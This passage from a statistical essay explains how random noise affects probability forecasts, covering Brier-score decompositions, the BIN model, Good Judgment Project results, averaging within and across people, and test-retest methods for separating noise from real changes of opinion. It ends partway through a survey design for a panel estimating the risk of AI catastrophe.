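The loss of accuracy grows with the square of the noise, so it can become substantial. The 12.5 points of noise estimated for Dutch men judging their chance of living to 75 would reduce accuracy by 0.016. Someone who answers from three remembered instances, each as likely to be favourable as not, has 29 points of noise and loses 0.083.

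Noise barely changes the Brier score for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.5% on some days and 2% on others, the noise worsens her average Brier score by less than 0.0001. But an insurer who set premiums from her answers would charge four times as much on the 2% days. A small Brier penalty is therefore poor evidence that noise is harmless in estimates of AI catastrophe.

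### Noise and scatter

A researcher who has only one answer per question can't see E, but can see how much the forecasts vary. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, showed how that variation enters the Brier score:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + (average forecast − frequency of events)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

Independent noise changes only the third term, the variance of the forecasts, which it raises by σ². Yates splits this variance into two parts. One is the minimum needed for forecasts to covary with outcomes, since they must then differ between events that happen and events that don't. The other, which he calls excess variability, contains all of the independent noise. It is the average of the variance among forecasts for events that happened and the variance among forecasts for events that didn't. Ariely and colleagues use his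 term "scatter" for the corresponding standard deviation.

But scatter sets only an upper limit on noise, because it also contains variation that isn't noise. The forecaster from the earlier example, who says 20% for half of her questions and 80% for the other half and is exactly right about these chances, has no noise. Yet most of the events that happen will have had an 80% forecast and some will have had 20%, so her excess variance is 0.058, a scatter of 24 points.

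Yates's formula also shows why Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. In his example, one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second one's. The variance of outcomes is 0.09 for the first and 0.2475 for the second. Subtracting this variance from each score leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second, so the second is the better diagnostician.

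### The bias, information and noise model

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed the BIN model, which separates useful variation in forecasts from useless variation. In their introductory example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. The variance of her forecasts and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so all of the variation is information.

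A second forecaster sees the first toss and the toss of an unrelated coin, and believes these two tosses decide the outcome. He says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. His forecasts have the same covariance with the outcome as the first forecaster's, 0.0625, but a variance of 0.1875. The difference between his variance and covariance, 0.125, is noise, and it raises his expected Brier score by the same amount, from the first forecaster's 0.125 to 0.25.

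For real events, the model uses latent variables, meaning quantities that nobody observes directly. The variable Z* is the sum of everything that bears on the event, including things nobody can know yet, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that matches how often events of this kind happen. The forecaster forms an impression, Z, from the evidence she has noticed, some of it relevant and some not. Three parameters describe how Z relates to Z*:

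| Parameter | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, μ | Mean of Z − mean of Z* | Tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of events |
| Information, γ | Covariance of Z and Z* | From 0 (knows nothing) to 1 (could foresee everything) |
| Noise, δ | Variance of Z − γ | Variation in impressions that is unrelated to the outcome |

She then has to turn her impression into a probability. The model assumes that she is unaware of her own bias and noise, so she takes Z as her best guess of Z* and believes that the remaining uncertainty has variance 1 − γ. Her forecast is

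p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A noisy forecaster will therefore be overconfident, because irrelevant evidence pushes her towards 0% or 100% as easily as relevant evidence does.

We can estimate a forecaster's noise only if we assume she is unaware of it. If she knew about it and corrected for it, her forecasts would look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information, in the amount γ²/(γ+δ).

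Even with the assumption, researchers need many events to estimate bias and noise, because both are patterns over many forecasts. Satopää and colleagues give the example of Nate Silver's 70% forecast that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. He may have been biased or noisy, or he may have been right to say 70% and seen the less likely outcome. A single forecast and its outcome can't show which explanation is correct.

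### Results from the Good Judgment Project

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The researchers rephrased the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and used each person's most recent forecast as of 30 days before the question resolved.

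The largest contrast is between untrained people working alone and "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the project grouped into their own teams. Both groups answered the same 140 questions.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, μ | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information, γ | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise, δ | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Usable information, γ²/(γ+δ) | 0.08 | 0.41 |
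| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

About a fifth of the events happened, so a person who said 20% every time would have scored 0.16, better than the untrained individuals. But Yates points out that choosing the right constant takes considerable knowledge.

The fourth row is the squared correlation between Z and Z*. It shows how much information a reader could get from the forecasts if he knew their noise and bias and corrected for both. Superforecasters have less than twice the information of untrained individuals but about five times the usable information. The untrained individuals' usable information would rise from 0.08 to 0.17 if only their noise matched the superforecasters', and to 0.22 if only their information did.

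On this measure information matters slightly more than noise, but Satopää and colleagues found the opposite for the Brier score. They estimate that the superforecasters' advantage in noise lowers the untrained group's expected score by 23.5%, compared with 15% for bias and 8.1% for information. The two results are compatible because the Brier score is calculated from the forecasts as stated, so it penalises the overconfidence that noise produces, while a reader who knows about the noise can correct for it by moving extreme forecasts towards the middle.

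The project selected superforecasters for their accuracy, and very noisy people are unlikely to qualify, so the superforecasters' low noise doesn't show that anyone learned to be less noisy. Training provides better evidence, because the project assigned people to it at random. A tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, designed mainly to reduce bias, lowered noise among people working alone from 0.91 to 0.70 and left information at 0.34. Their Brier score improved from 0.21 to 0.19.

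Satopää and colleagues also calculate that eliminating noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half. This figure needs some care, because the benefit of removing noise depends on what else changes. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 0% or 100% at random would score 0.5 on average. Giving her perfect information first would achieve nothing, since her answers would still be random, and removing the noise afterwards would lower her score by 0.5. If the noise were removed first, that would lower her score by 0.25, and adding information would lower it by another 0.25. Averaged over both orders, removing noise accounts for 0.375 of the improvement and adding information for 0.125.

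The figure of one half is an average of this kind, taken over all orders in which a forecaster could become perfect. The fitted model gives untrained individuals an expected score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.19 they actually achieved. Removing their noise and changing nothing else would lower the expected score to 0.15, a reduction of 40%. The model is much more accurate about the difference between the groups, which it puts at about 0.12, compared with an actual difference of 0.11.

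### Why BIN noise is so much larger than occasion noise

In the fitted model, noise worsens untrained individuals' Brier scores by about 0.10, while a retest of students suggests an effect of 0.005. Occasion noise alone would need a standard deviation of more than 30 points to worsen scores by 0.10. Someone who said 50% on Monday could then easily say 20% or 80% on Tuesday.

The two figures measure different things. In the BIN model, noise is all variation in forecasters' impressions that is unrelated to the outcome. Nobody answered the same question twice with the same information, so the data can't separate occasion noise from the rest. Suppose Ben consistently overrates the chance of coups because he once lived through one. He would give the same inflated answer every day, so he has no occasion noise. But the model assigns one bias to the whole group and treats its members as interchangeable,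 so Ben's personal tendency counts as noise, as would a stable misreading of one country.

BIN noise is therefore closer to what Kahneman and his co-authors call system noise, which includes level noise and stable pattern noise. If the tournament's forecasters had occasion noise of 7 to 12.5 points, it would account for 0.005 to 0.016, or between a twentieth and a sixth of the total. This is only a rough guess, because the occasion noise figures come from students and Dutch survey respondents.

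Good Judgment, a forecasting company, says that the best forecasters are about half as noisy as the rest. This agrees with the model's figures if "noisy" refers to standard deviation, since √0.28 is about half of √1.02. But it doesn't show that superforecasters repeat themselves twice as closely, which someone could test only by asking them again. In a contest that the company announced for 2022, participants were to forecast about 15 events alone and then again a week or so later. The second time, they could see other people's forecasts and reasons, so a changed answer might reflect new information.

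### Averaging one person's answers

The simplest way to reduce occasion noise is to ask several times and average. If the errors are independent, the average of k answers has noise with variance σ²/k, while the considered judgment stays the same. Substituting σ²/k into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The table applies it to answers with a reliability of 0.72 and noise of 7 points.

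| Answers averaged | Reliability | Ceiling on correlations | Remaining noise | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 7.0 points | 0.0049 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 4.9 points | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 4.0 points | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 3.1 points | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.2 points | 0.0005 |

Averaging two answers removes half of the noise variance in a single answer, and adding eight more removes only another 40% of it. These gains require independent errors. If the errors in two answers correlate at 0.5, averaging them removes only a quarter of the variance.

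This is the right kind of averaging for finding out what Ana thinks. Asking Ben would not help with that, but it is usually a better way to learn about the event itself.

### Why a second person usually helps more

Each answer to a question about one event can be split into the correct value, a bias that everyone in the group shares, the person's own stable error, and occasion noise. If n people each answer k times, the expected squared error of the overall average is

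bias² + stable variance/n + occasion variance/(nk)

Averaging in a second answer from the same person halves only the last term, while averaging in a second person's answer halves the last two. In this model, the second person is therefore more useful unless people have no stable differences, in which case the two are equally useful. The formula assumes that the second person is drawn from the same group. A well-informed forecaster gains less, or may lose accuracy, if the second person knows much less than she does.

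In the invented panel, the variance in log-odds is 2.25 for stable differences and 0.49 for occasion noise. The right-hand column of the table adds a shared bias of 1 in log-odds, for example when a panel's estimates centre on 10% but should centre on 23%.

| Who answers | Squared error without shared bias | With a shared bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 2.74 | 3.74 |
| One person, twice | 2.50 | 3.50 |
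| One person, ten times | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| Two people, once each | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| Two people, twice each | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Ten people, once each | 0.27 | 1.27 |

The error can't fall below 2.25 however often one member answers, and averaging one answer each from two people already brings it well below that. If the number of answers is fixed, the panel's organiser should get each one from a different person. Asking everyone twice makes sense for accuracy only if finding another member costs more than about nine times as much as asking a question. The organiser still needs some repeat answers to estimate the occasion noise.

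### Experiments with probabilities

Ariely and colleagues tested this comparison directly. They asked 64 people at the University of North Carolina for the probability that one American city had more inhabitants than another. Each person judged the same statements twice within a session of about an hour, with repeats at least 100 questions apart, and earned more for better probabilities. The researchers then paired people at random and compared three scores:

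| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.252 |
| Average of one person's two answers | 0.250 |
| Average of one answer from each of two people | 0.234 |

Half of the statements were true, so a person who always said 50% would have scored 0.250. Averaging a person's own answers brought almost no benefit, while averaging across two people helped modestly but consistently. Yet the correlation between answers was not much higher within a person (0.66) than between people (0.57). Ariely and colleagues suggest that correlation may not capture what determines the benefit of averaging. Two people may each know something the other doesn't, while one person's second answer draws on the same knowledge as the first.

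The gain of 0.002 from averaging one person's answers is surprisingly small. By algebra alone, averaging two answers improves on the average of their Brier scores by a quarter of the mean squared difference between the answers. A gain of 0.002 would therefore mean that a person's two answers typically differed by about 9 percentage points. But participants used the whole scale, with many answers at 0%, 50% and 100%, so a correlation of 0.66 would imply typical differences of more than 20 points. Because the published figures are hard to reconcile, the advantage of asking a second person is better supported than the claim that a second answer from the same person adds almost no accuracy.

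The same paper reanalysed data from 60 Swedish students who had compared countries on measures such as population and life expectancy. A single student's answers had an average Brier score of 0.174. Averaging the answers of 3 students reduced it to 0.153, 6 to 0.148 and all 60 to 0.142. Adding the first two students therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement gained by averaging all 60.

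### Experiments with quantities

Most other research on averaging one person's estimates has used quantities instead of probabilities. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people general-knowledge questions and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, but not nearly as accurate as the average of guesses from two people. Averaging helped more when more time passed before the second guess.

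Researchers disagree about whether that effect of delay is dependable. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) count the replication by Steegen and colleagues (2014) among the studies that confirmed it. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, cite a preregistered replication that did not find it.

In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make people's second guesses more useful. They told one group to suppose that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Another group simply estimated again. Second estimates were about as accurate as first ones in both groups, but averaging the two helped more in the first group, probably because the errors in its members' two estimates had less in common. This is a sensible way to improve one forecaster's estimate, but it no longer measures occasion noise, because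 the instructions change how the person thinks about the question.

Van Dolder and van den Assem provide by far the largest test. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to a Dutch casino chain could guess how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, and those closest to the true number shared €100,000. The three contests produced almost 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people each year guessed more than once. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, because guesses at large numbers tend to be too high or too low by some multiple.

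In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for people's first guesses, 2.73 for their second guesses, and 2.47 for the average of the two. The results were similar in the other years. But ten guesses from the same person were worth no more than 1.6 to 2.0 guesses from different people.

Some of that benefit came from learning, since later guesses were better than earlier ones. After van Dolder and van den Assem removed this effect by averaging the guesses in random order, they estimated that even infinitely many guesses from one person would be worth only about 1.5 people. In their model, the number of people is

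1 + occasion variance / stable variance

so stable personal errors must have about twice the variance of occasion noise. That corresponds to a reliability across people of about 0.67, close to the upper end of the Dutch survival estimates. For the invented panel, the formula gives 1.2 people.

In the casino data, averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when they were made at the same time and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. Over the same range, the correlation between the two guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. The players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Players with several entries also had a reason to vary their guesses, which would make the guesses differ by more than occasion noise alone.

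The casino study gives a good idea of how little one person can gain from averaging her own guesses about objects in a jar. When people answer a remote question about the future, their opinions may be less stable and their answers noisier, in which case averaging in a second answer would improve accuracy more.

### What averaging across people loses

Forecasters sometimes disagree because they know different things, but averaging treats all disagreement as error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, used the BIN model to compare ways of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. It found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and combined information from different forecasters.

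Simple averaging can produce probabilities that are too moderate. Among the 60 Swedish students, statements to which a single student gave a probability above 50% were true about 82% of the time, and statements with a group average above 50% were true about 95% of the time. But the average probabilities were not extreme enough to match that accuracy, so the group looked underconfident. This can happen when people have different evidence. If one juror knows of a strong alibi for the defendant and another has seen a convincing forensic report that clears him, each may say he is 80% likely to be innocent. Together they have reason to say more than 80%, but their average is still 80%.

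Ariely and colleagues advise a decision maker to treat the probability as considerably more extreme than the average if the forecasters share little information, and as roughly equal to the average if they share nearly all of it. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe have often read the same arguments, which is a reason not to make their average more extreme, though nobody has measured how much their information overlaps.

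The choice of scale also matters more for rare events than for others. In the experiments with cities and countries, averaging percentages and averaging log-odds gave essentially the same results. But if one person says 0.1% and another says 10%, averaging the percentages gives about 5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1%. Ariely and colleagues note that researchers had not yet worked out which method is better for events less likely than 1%.

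### Why shared bias survives

Averaging more people or more answers doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, because the formula doesn't divide bias² by anything. In the 2015 casino contest, for example, the glass contained 22,186 chips, but the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses, which is the appropriate average for logarithmic errors, was 41,278. In the two earlier years the geometric mean was too low, by 19% and 32%, so the direction of the bias in one year didn't reliably predict its direction in the next.

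The crowd was still much more accurate than its members. The squared logarithmic error of the 2015 average was 0.39, while people's first guesses had a mean squared error of 3.45. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) notes that averages across people typically beat even a person with a very good track record. With 400,000 guesses, the average of 41,278 was very precise, but nothing in the guesses indicated that it was nearly twice the number of chips later counted.

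There are no outcomes to count yet for AI catastrophe. Suppose 100 members of the invented panel answer once each, and their answers average 10% when combined in log-odds. The standard error of that average is 0.17 in log-odds, so a new sample of 100 would probably average between about 7% and 14%. Occasion noise contributes less than a fifth of the variance that remains after averaging. The medians that real panels report for AI risk are also steadier than individual answers because they combine many people's answers. If all the members have overlooked the same danger or believed the same bad argument, the new sample will repeat that mistake.

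## Telling noise from a real change of mind

Suppose a member of the invented panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% in March and 20% in April. Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone whether she read something that raised her considered judgment or just gave a different answer on a different day.

However long the gap between sittings, the second estimate can be affected by memory of the first or by news that arrived in between. *Two Path Analytic Models Of Test Retest Reliability* warns that a retest can overstate reliability after a few days and understate it after several months.

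The effect of memory is hard to remove within a single survey. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people about their earlier answers after an average of 20 minutes. Sixty percent could reproduce them, and the researchers estimated that 17% of these did so from memory. Neither a longer wait within the survey nor a task meant to interfere with memory reduced the effect.

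Long gaps have another problem besides news, because the first survey may change people's answers to the next. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) compared interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found convincing evidence of this effect for at least some questions. Someone asked in March for the probability of an AI catastrophe may start reading about the subject in April because of the survey. If she then changes her mind, the change is real, but people who weren't surveyed would not have had the same reason to change theirs.

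### Asking three times

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise proposed a way to separate noise from real change by asking people the same question three times. Real changes of mind accumulate, so a person's considered judgments drift further apart over time, while independent noise affects any two answers equally, whether they are given one month apart or two. If the first and third answers agree less well than consecutive answers do, real change probably explains the difference.

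The method needs the three correlations between the three sets of answers. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out its assumptions. Noise is independent of everything else, reliability (R) is the same each time, and considered judgments in the first session affect those in the third only through those in the second. Write s₁₂ for the stability between the first two sessions, meaning the correlation between people's considered judgments in them. Then

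r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Dividing r₁₂ or r₂₃ by R then gives the stability between those two sessions.

Suppose again that news moves the invented panel's members by independent amounts, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, but this time it does so between each session and the next. Their answers would correlate at 0.70 between the first two sessions, 0.77 between the last two, and 0.62 between the first and third. The three-session formula gives a reliability of 0.70 × 0.77 / 0.62, or 0.87. This is higher than the panel's original 0.82 because the news has spread the members' opinions further apart. The noise variance works out at 0.49, which is the value assumed for the panel.

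In this example, reliability rises with the spread of opinion. Hout and Hastings point out that when reliability varies between sessions, the formula gives the reliability of the middle one. That helps with probability judgments, because people's answers may take a session or two to settle.

The correlations from Whitcomb's three-session study of students were 0.741, 0.694 and 0.737. If 0.694 is the correlation between the first and third sessions, the reliability is 0.741 × 0.737 / 0.694, or about 0.79, and the stability from one session to the next is about 0.94. These estimates are only an illustration, because the correlations came from different blocks of questions and did not differ significantly from one another. If all three were really equal, at about 0.72, the reliability would be 0.72 and the students would not have changed their minds.

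Memory could also explain the pattern. Students probably remember last week's answers better than those from two weeks ago, which would raise the correlations between neighbouring sessions but not the one between the first and third. A reliability of 0.69, no changes of mind, and errors that correlate at 0.15 between neighbouring sessions would produce almost the same three correlations. The formula would then overstate the reliability and imply changes of mind that never happened.

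Hout and Hastings applied Heise's method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, whose interviews were two years apart. Median reliability was 0.92 for facts about the respondents and 0.66 for attitudes. Some of the facts can't change, such as the religion someone was raised in, so their stability should be 1. The estimates were close to 1 for the demographic and religious facts of this kind, which is good evidence that the method can detect stability.

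But the method can also produce impossible estimates. Reliability can't exceed 1, yet five questions had an estimated reliability of about 1.1, and one had an estimate of 10. Since r₁₂ and r₂₃ can't exceed 1, an estimate of 10 means that r₁₃ was at most 0.1, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error. Hout and Hastings had no standard errors for their estimates. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, which used interviews up to 2014 and additional statistical models, put 45% of the questions above 0.70, compared with 62% in the earlier report.

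The assumption that the first session matters only through the second can also fail. Hout and Hastings suspect that it did for employment, because their interviews spanned a recession. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working in 2010 than someone who had no job in either year. The same can happen with forecasts. If an alarming incident raises a person's considered judgment in April and she has calmed down by May, her first and third answers will agree, but the second will differ. The formula counts the temporary rise as noise, although she really did change her mind.

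Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, distinguish noise from real change by testing whether changes last. In one of their models, people adjust their previous answer, so a change carries over into all later answers. In the other, people have a settled view and depart from it only temporarily. The models make different predictions about the third answers of people whose first two disagree. Those answers will tend to be closer to the second than to the first if the changes were lasting, and about equally close to both if people were only varying around a settled view.

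Kiley and Vaisey fitted a combination of the two models to 183 questions from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. Most of the apparent change was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also somewhat more common in public behaviour and beliefs about high-profile issues than in private attitudes. So when an American adult gives a new answer to a familiar survey question, a fair first guess is that they will return to their old one. That guess is weaker for questions about AI, because people have had less time to settle on a view and new developments are much more frequent.

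### The smallest change that stands out

These calculations describe groups. For a single person, a researcher can check whether two answers differ by more than noise would normally produce. She needs only the two answers and the standard error of measurement, which she must take from an earlier study of similar people.

If the noise is normal and independent, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of √2 times the standard error of measurement, and 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The smallest detectable change is therefore

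1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

For the invented panel this is 1.96 × 1.41 × 0.7, or 1.94 in log-odds, so the odds must change by a factor of seven. A member who first said 10% must later go above about 44% or below about 1.6% to pass that threshold. The right-hand column of the table uses the students' noise of 0.38, which may not hold for probabilities near zero.

| First answer | Second answer must lie outside (noise 0.7) | Second answer must lie outside (noise 0.38) |
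|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% to 6.6% | 0.35% to 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.6% to 44% | 3.7% to 24% |
| 50% | 13% to 87% | 26% to 74% |

The member's change from 10% to 20% is well below the limit. Noise alone would produce a change at least that large about 40% of the time.

Her opinion may still have changed. If a member's considered judgment really rises from 10% to 23%, her two answers will differ by more than the limit only about one time in six, so the test will usually miss a change that would matter a great deal to anyone using her estimate. Asking her several times on each occasion would help if the errors are independent. With four answers each time, the limit halves to 0.97 in log-odds, so someone who started at 10% would have to go above 23% or below 4% to exceed it.

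In a large panel, noise is also easy to mistake for a real change of mind. Even if nothing happens between two sittings, about 5 members in 100 will change their estimates by more than the limit. A journalist who interviews the member whose estimate changed most may well be talking to the one whose answers are noisiest. Members whose first answers were unusual will also tend to move back towards the group. If the panel's considered judgments centre on 10%, members who first say 50% will average about 40% the next time, because noise had raised some of their first answers.

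Group averages can reveal much smaller shifts because independent noise mostly cancels. If the same 100 members answer twice, the standard error of their average change is 0.99/√100, or about 0.1 in log-odds. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a detectable shift of 0.19, so an average that started at 10% only has to rise above 11.9% or fall below 8.4%. Asking the same people both times removes their stable differences from the comparison. With a new sample of 100 each time, the average would have to rise above about 15% or fall below 6.6%.

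The average estimate can still shift because the questionnaire changed, for example if only the April version opens with questions about cyberattacks. A larger panel would not remove this shift, but would make it look more certain.

### Movement and uncertainty

A person who keeps learning about an event should, on average, become more certain whether it will happen. If her estimate keeps moving but she stays as unsure as ever, she is probably responding to something other than information. Augenblick and Rabin turned this observation into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; published in a journal in 2021).

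The test requires a series of probabilities from each person, but the researcher doesn't need to know what she learned. Movement is the sum of the squared changes from each probability to the next. Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is the person's current probability, and it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If she is a Bayesian, meaning that she starts from the correct probability and revises it correctly by the rules of probability, her expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

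1. If she revises her probability from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)].
2. Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives (2p − 1)(p − q).
3. A Bayesian can't expect to revise her estimate in any particular direction, because she would then have revised it already. So q equals p on average, and the whole expression averages to zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses. The probability that both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

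Now suppose a panel member's answers over five months are 10%, 20%, 10%, 25% and 10%.

| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.0100 | −0.0700 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0700 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 |
| 25% to 10% | 0.0225 | 0.0975 |
| **Total** | **0.065** | **0** |

She has moved by 0.065 and is exactly as uncertain as when she started. This looks like noise, but a single path can't prove it, because a Bayesian's movement and reduction in uncertainty have to be equal only on average. A Bayesian who heard alarming news in the second and fourth months and reassuring news in the third and fifth would give the same answers.

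Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single path would be suspicious. For a Bayesian who starts at 10%, total movement will exceed 1.64 less than 5% of the time. At this member's pace, reaching that total would take more than eight years of monthly answers. They describe the limit as conservative because it has to hold for every possible sequence of evidence. No comparable lower limit exists for a single path, because a Bayesian may receive only tiny pieces of news that all point the same way.

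The excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is expected to be zero at every revision, whatever the event or evidence. A researcher can therefore pool revisions from many people and questions, so that good and bad luck cancel, and test whether the average excess differs from zero. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 46 paths like the one above.

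The test needs forecasts from many people about many unrelated events. If 46 panel members follow the same news about AI and the news really does swing back and forth, all of them will show excess movement without any noise, and their paths will provide little more evidence than one. This makes the test hard to apply to a single question such as AI catastrophe.

Augenblick and Rabin analyzed nearly 600,000 probabilities that 3,408 people in the Good Judgment Project gave between 2011 and 2014 for 291 events in world politics. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. The excess was partly a personal trait, since forecasters' scores for it in the two halves of a year correlated at 0.23, and at 0.71 among those who had made more forecasts than average.

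Occasion noise produces excess movement because it makes people revise without learning anything. If the noise in each answer is independent with variance σ², it raises the average excess per revision by 2σ². The forecasters' average excess was 0.0137, so noise would need a standard deviation of √(0.0137/2), or about 8 percentage points, to explain all of it. Noise has to shrink near 0% and 100%, so Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the standard deviation would need to be 13 points for an answer of 50%. They consider that implausibly large for measurement error.

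It looks less implausible when compared with actual retests, which imply noise of about 7 points for the students and 12 to 17 points for the Dutch survey respondents. But tournament forecasters chose when to update, so they may have revised mostly when they had a reason to, which should make them less noisy than people who answer a survey afresh. Noise could account for much of the 20%, and these data can't rule out that it accounts for all of it. Augenblick and Rabin add that if people's beliefs themselves fluctuate at random, the test is right to count those fluctuations as departures from Bayesian reasoning.

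Overreaction also produces excess movement. In one of their examples, a person starts at 20% and receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. A Bayesian would move to 50% or 6%, depending on the signal, while someone who counts the signal twice would move to 80% or 1.5%. The person who counts it twice has an expected movement of 0.138 but an expected reduction in uncertainty of only 0.098. Noise of 14 points would produce the same excess, so a researcher can't tell from the test alone whether she is noisy or overreacting. Neglecting prior knowledge has a similar effect.

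Overreaction seems especially likely where news arrives in small pieces. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Underreaction makes estimates move less, so a noisy forecaster who is too slow to accept good evidence may still pass the test.

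The order of the changes is another clue. Independent noise tends to reverse, because an answer that was too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, so successive changes are negatively correlated. According to Augenblick and Rabin, overreaction in their model causes this correlation only indirectly, through a tendency to return towards 50%. The panel member's changes of +10, −10, +15 and −15 points switch direction every time, which is consistent with noise but also with someone overreacting to each headline and reconsidering a month later.

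Excess movement can be far larger than 20%. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to the wages that people in a nationally representative survey expected to be offered. Movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. An expected wage has no fixed scale from 0 to 1, so the test has to measure uncertainty by the variance of the wages a person thinks possible.

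### Designing the questions

All of these methods analyse answers people have already given. A researcher who can plan the survey has better options, because she can also collect evidence about the noise.

One way to measure noise is to ask two equivalent questions in the same session. Early on, participants might give the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before 2100, and later the probability that the world reaches 2100 without one. The researcher subtracts the second answer from 100% and compares the result with the first. Participants learn little about AI in half an hour, so nearly all of the difference is noise, apart from any average gap that the wording causes. The new wording also makes it harder to copy a remembered number, though someone who remembers saying 10% can easily work out that the matching answer is 90%. Mood is a greater difficulty, because a mood that lasts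 through the session can affect both answers, and comparing them doesn't reveal its effect.

Comparing sessions reveals such moods, but differences between sessions can also reflect real changes of mind. Armor describes a model for this situation that uses several questions asked on several occasions. He begins by objecting that a common way of estimating reliability counts change over time as error even when the change is real. If a person's answers to related questions all move in the same direction between sessions and then stay there, the movement is better interpreted as a real change than as several independent errors.

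Control questions help to measure noise across sessions. These are questions on which no news can arrive, such as whether it snowed in Paris on a given April day in 1911. Few people know the answer, so they have to give a probability, and unless they look it up they will know no more a month later. Changes in these answers must come from occasion noise or further thought. Assuming that the noise is equally large on both kinds of question,

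variance of real changes = variance of changes on the AI question − variance of changes on the control questions

The weak point is the assumption that people's answers to the control questions are as noisy as their answers to the AI question. The control questions should at least get answers in the same range as the AI question, because answers near 2% and answers near 50% differ in how noisy they are. A question about snow in Paris also requires no chain of argument, so people may answer it more consistently. A question about a supervolcano eruption before 2100 is more like one about AI catastrophe, but occasional news about volcanoes could really change people's minds. Using both kinds of question seems best.

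Finally, after participants answer, the researcher can ask what they have read, heard or discussed since the last session that bears on the question. She can then compare how answers changed among people who report something and among those who report nothing. De Bresser did a simple version of this when he looked separately at respondents whose health had stayed the same.

People have to fill in the log after giving their estimate, because listing three alarming articles first may raise the number they give. They should also fill it in before seeing their previous estimate. Someone who sees that she has gone from 10% to 20% will probably find a reason for the change, whether or not that reason had any effect. Even a well-timed log is incomplete, because people forget what influenced them.

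### A study plan

The organiser of the invented panel could combine these methods in three sessions, six weeks apart, with 200 people. In each session, participants would answer about 40 questions in mixed order:

- five questions about AI risks, each in two equivalent versions at opposite ends of the session
- ten control questions that tend to get low probabilities
- twenty forecasts of events that will resolve within a year, with each person's set drawn from a pool of about 200

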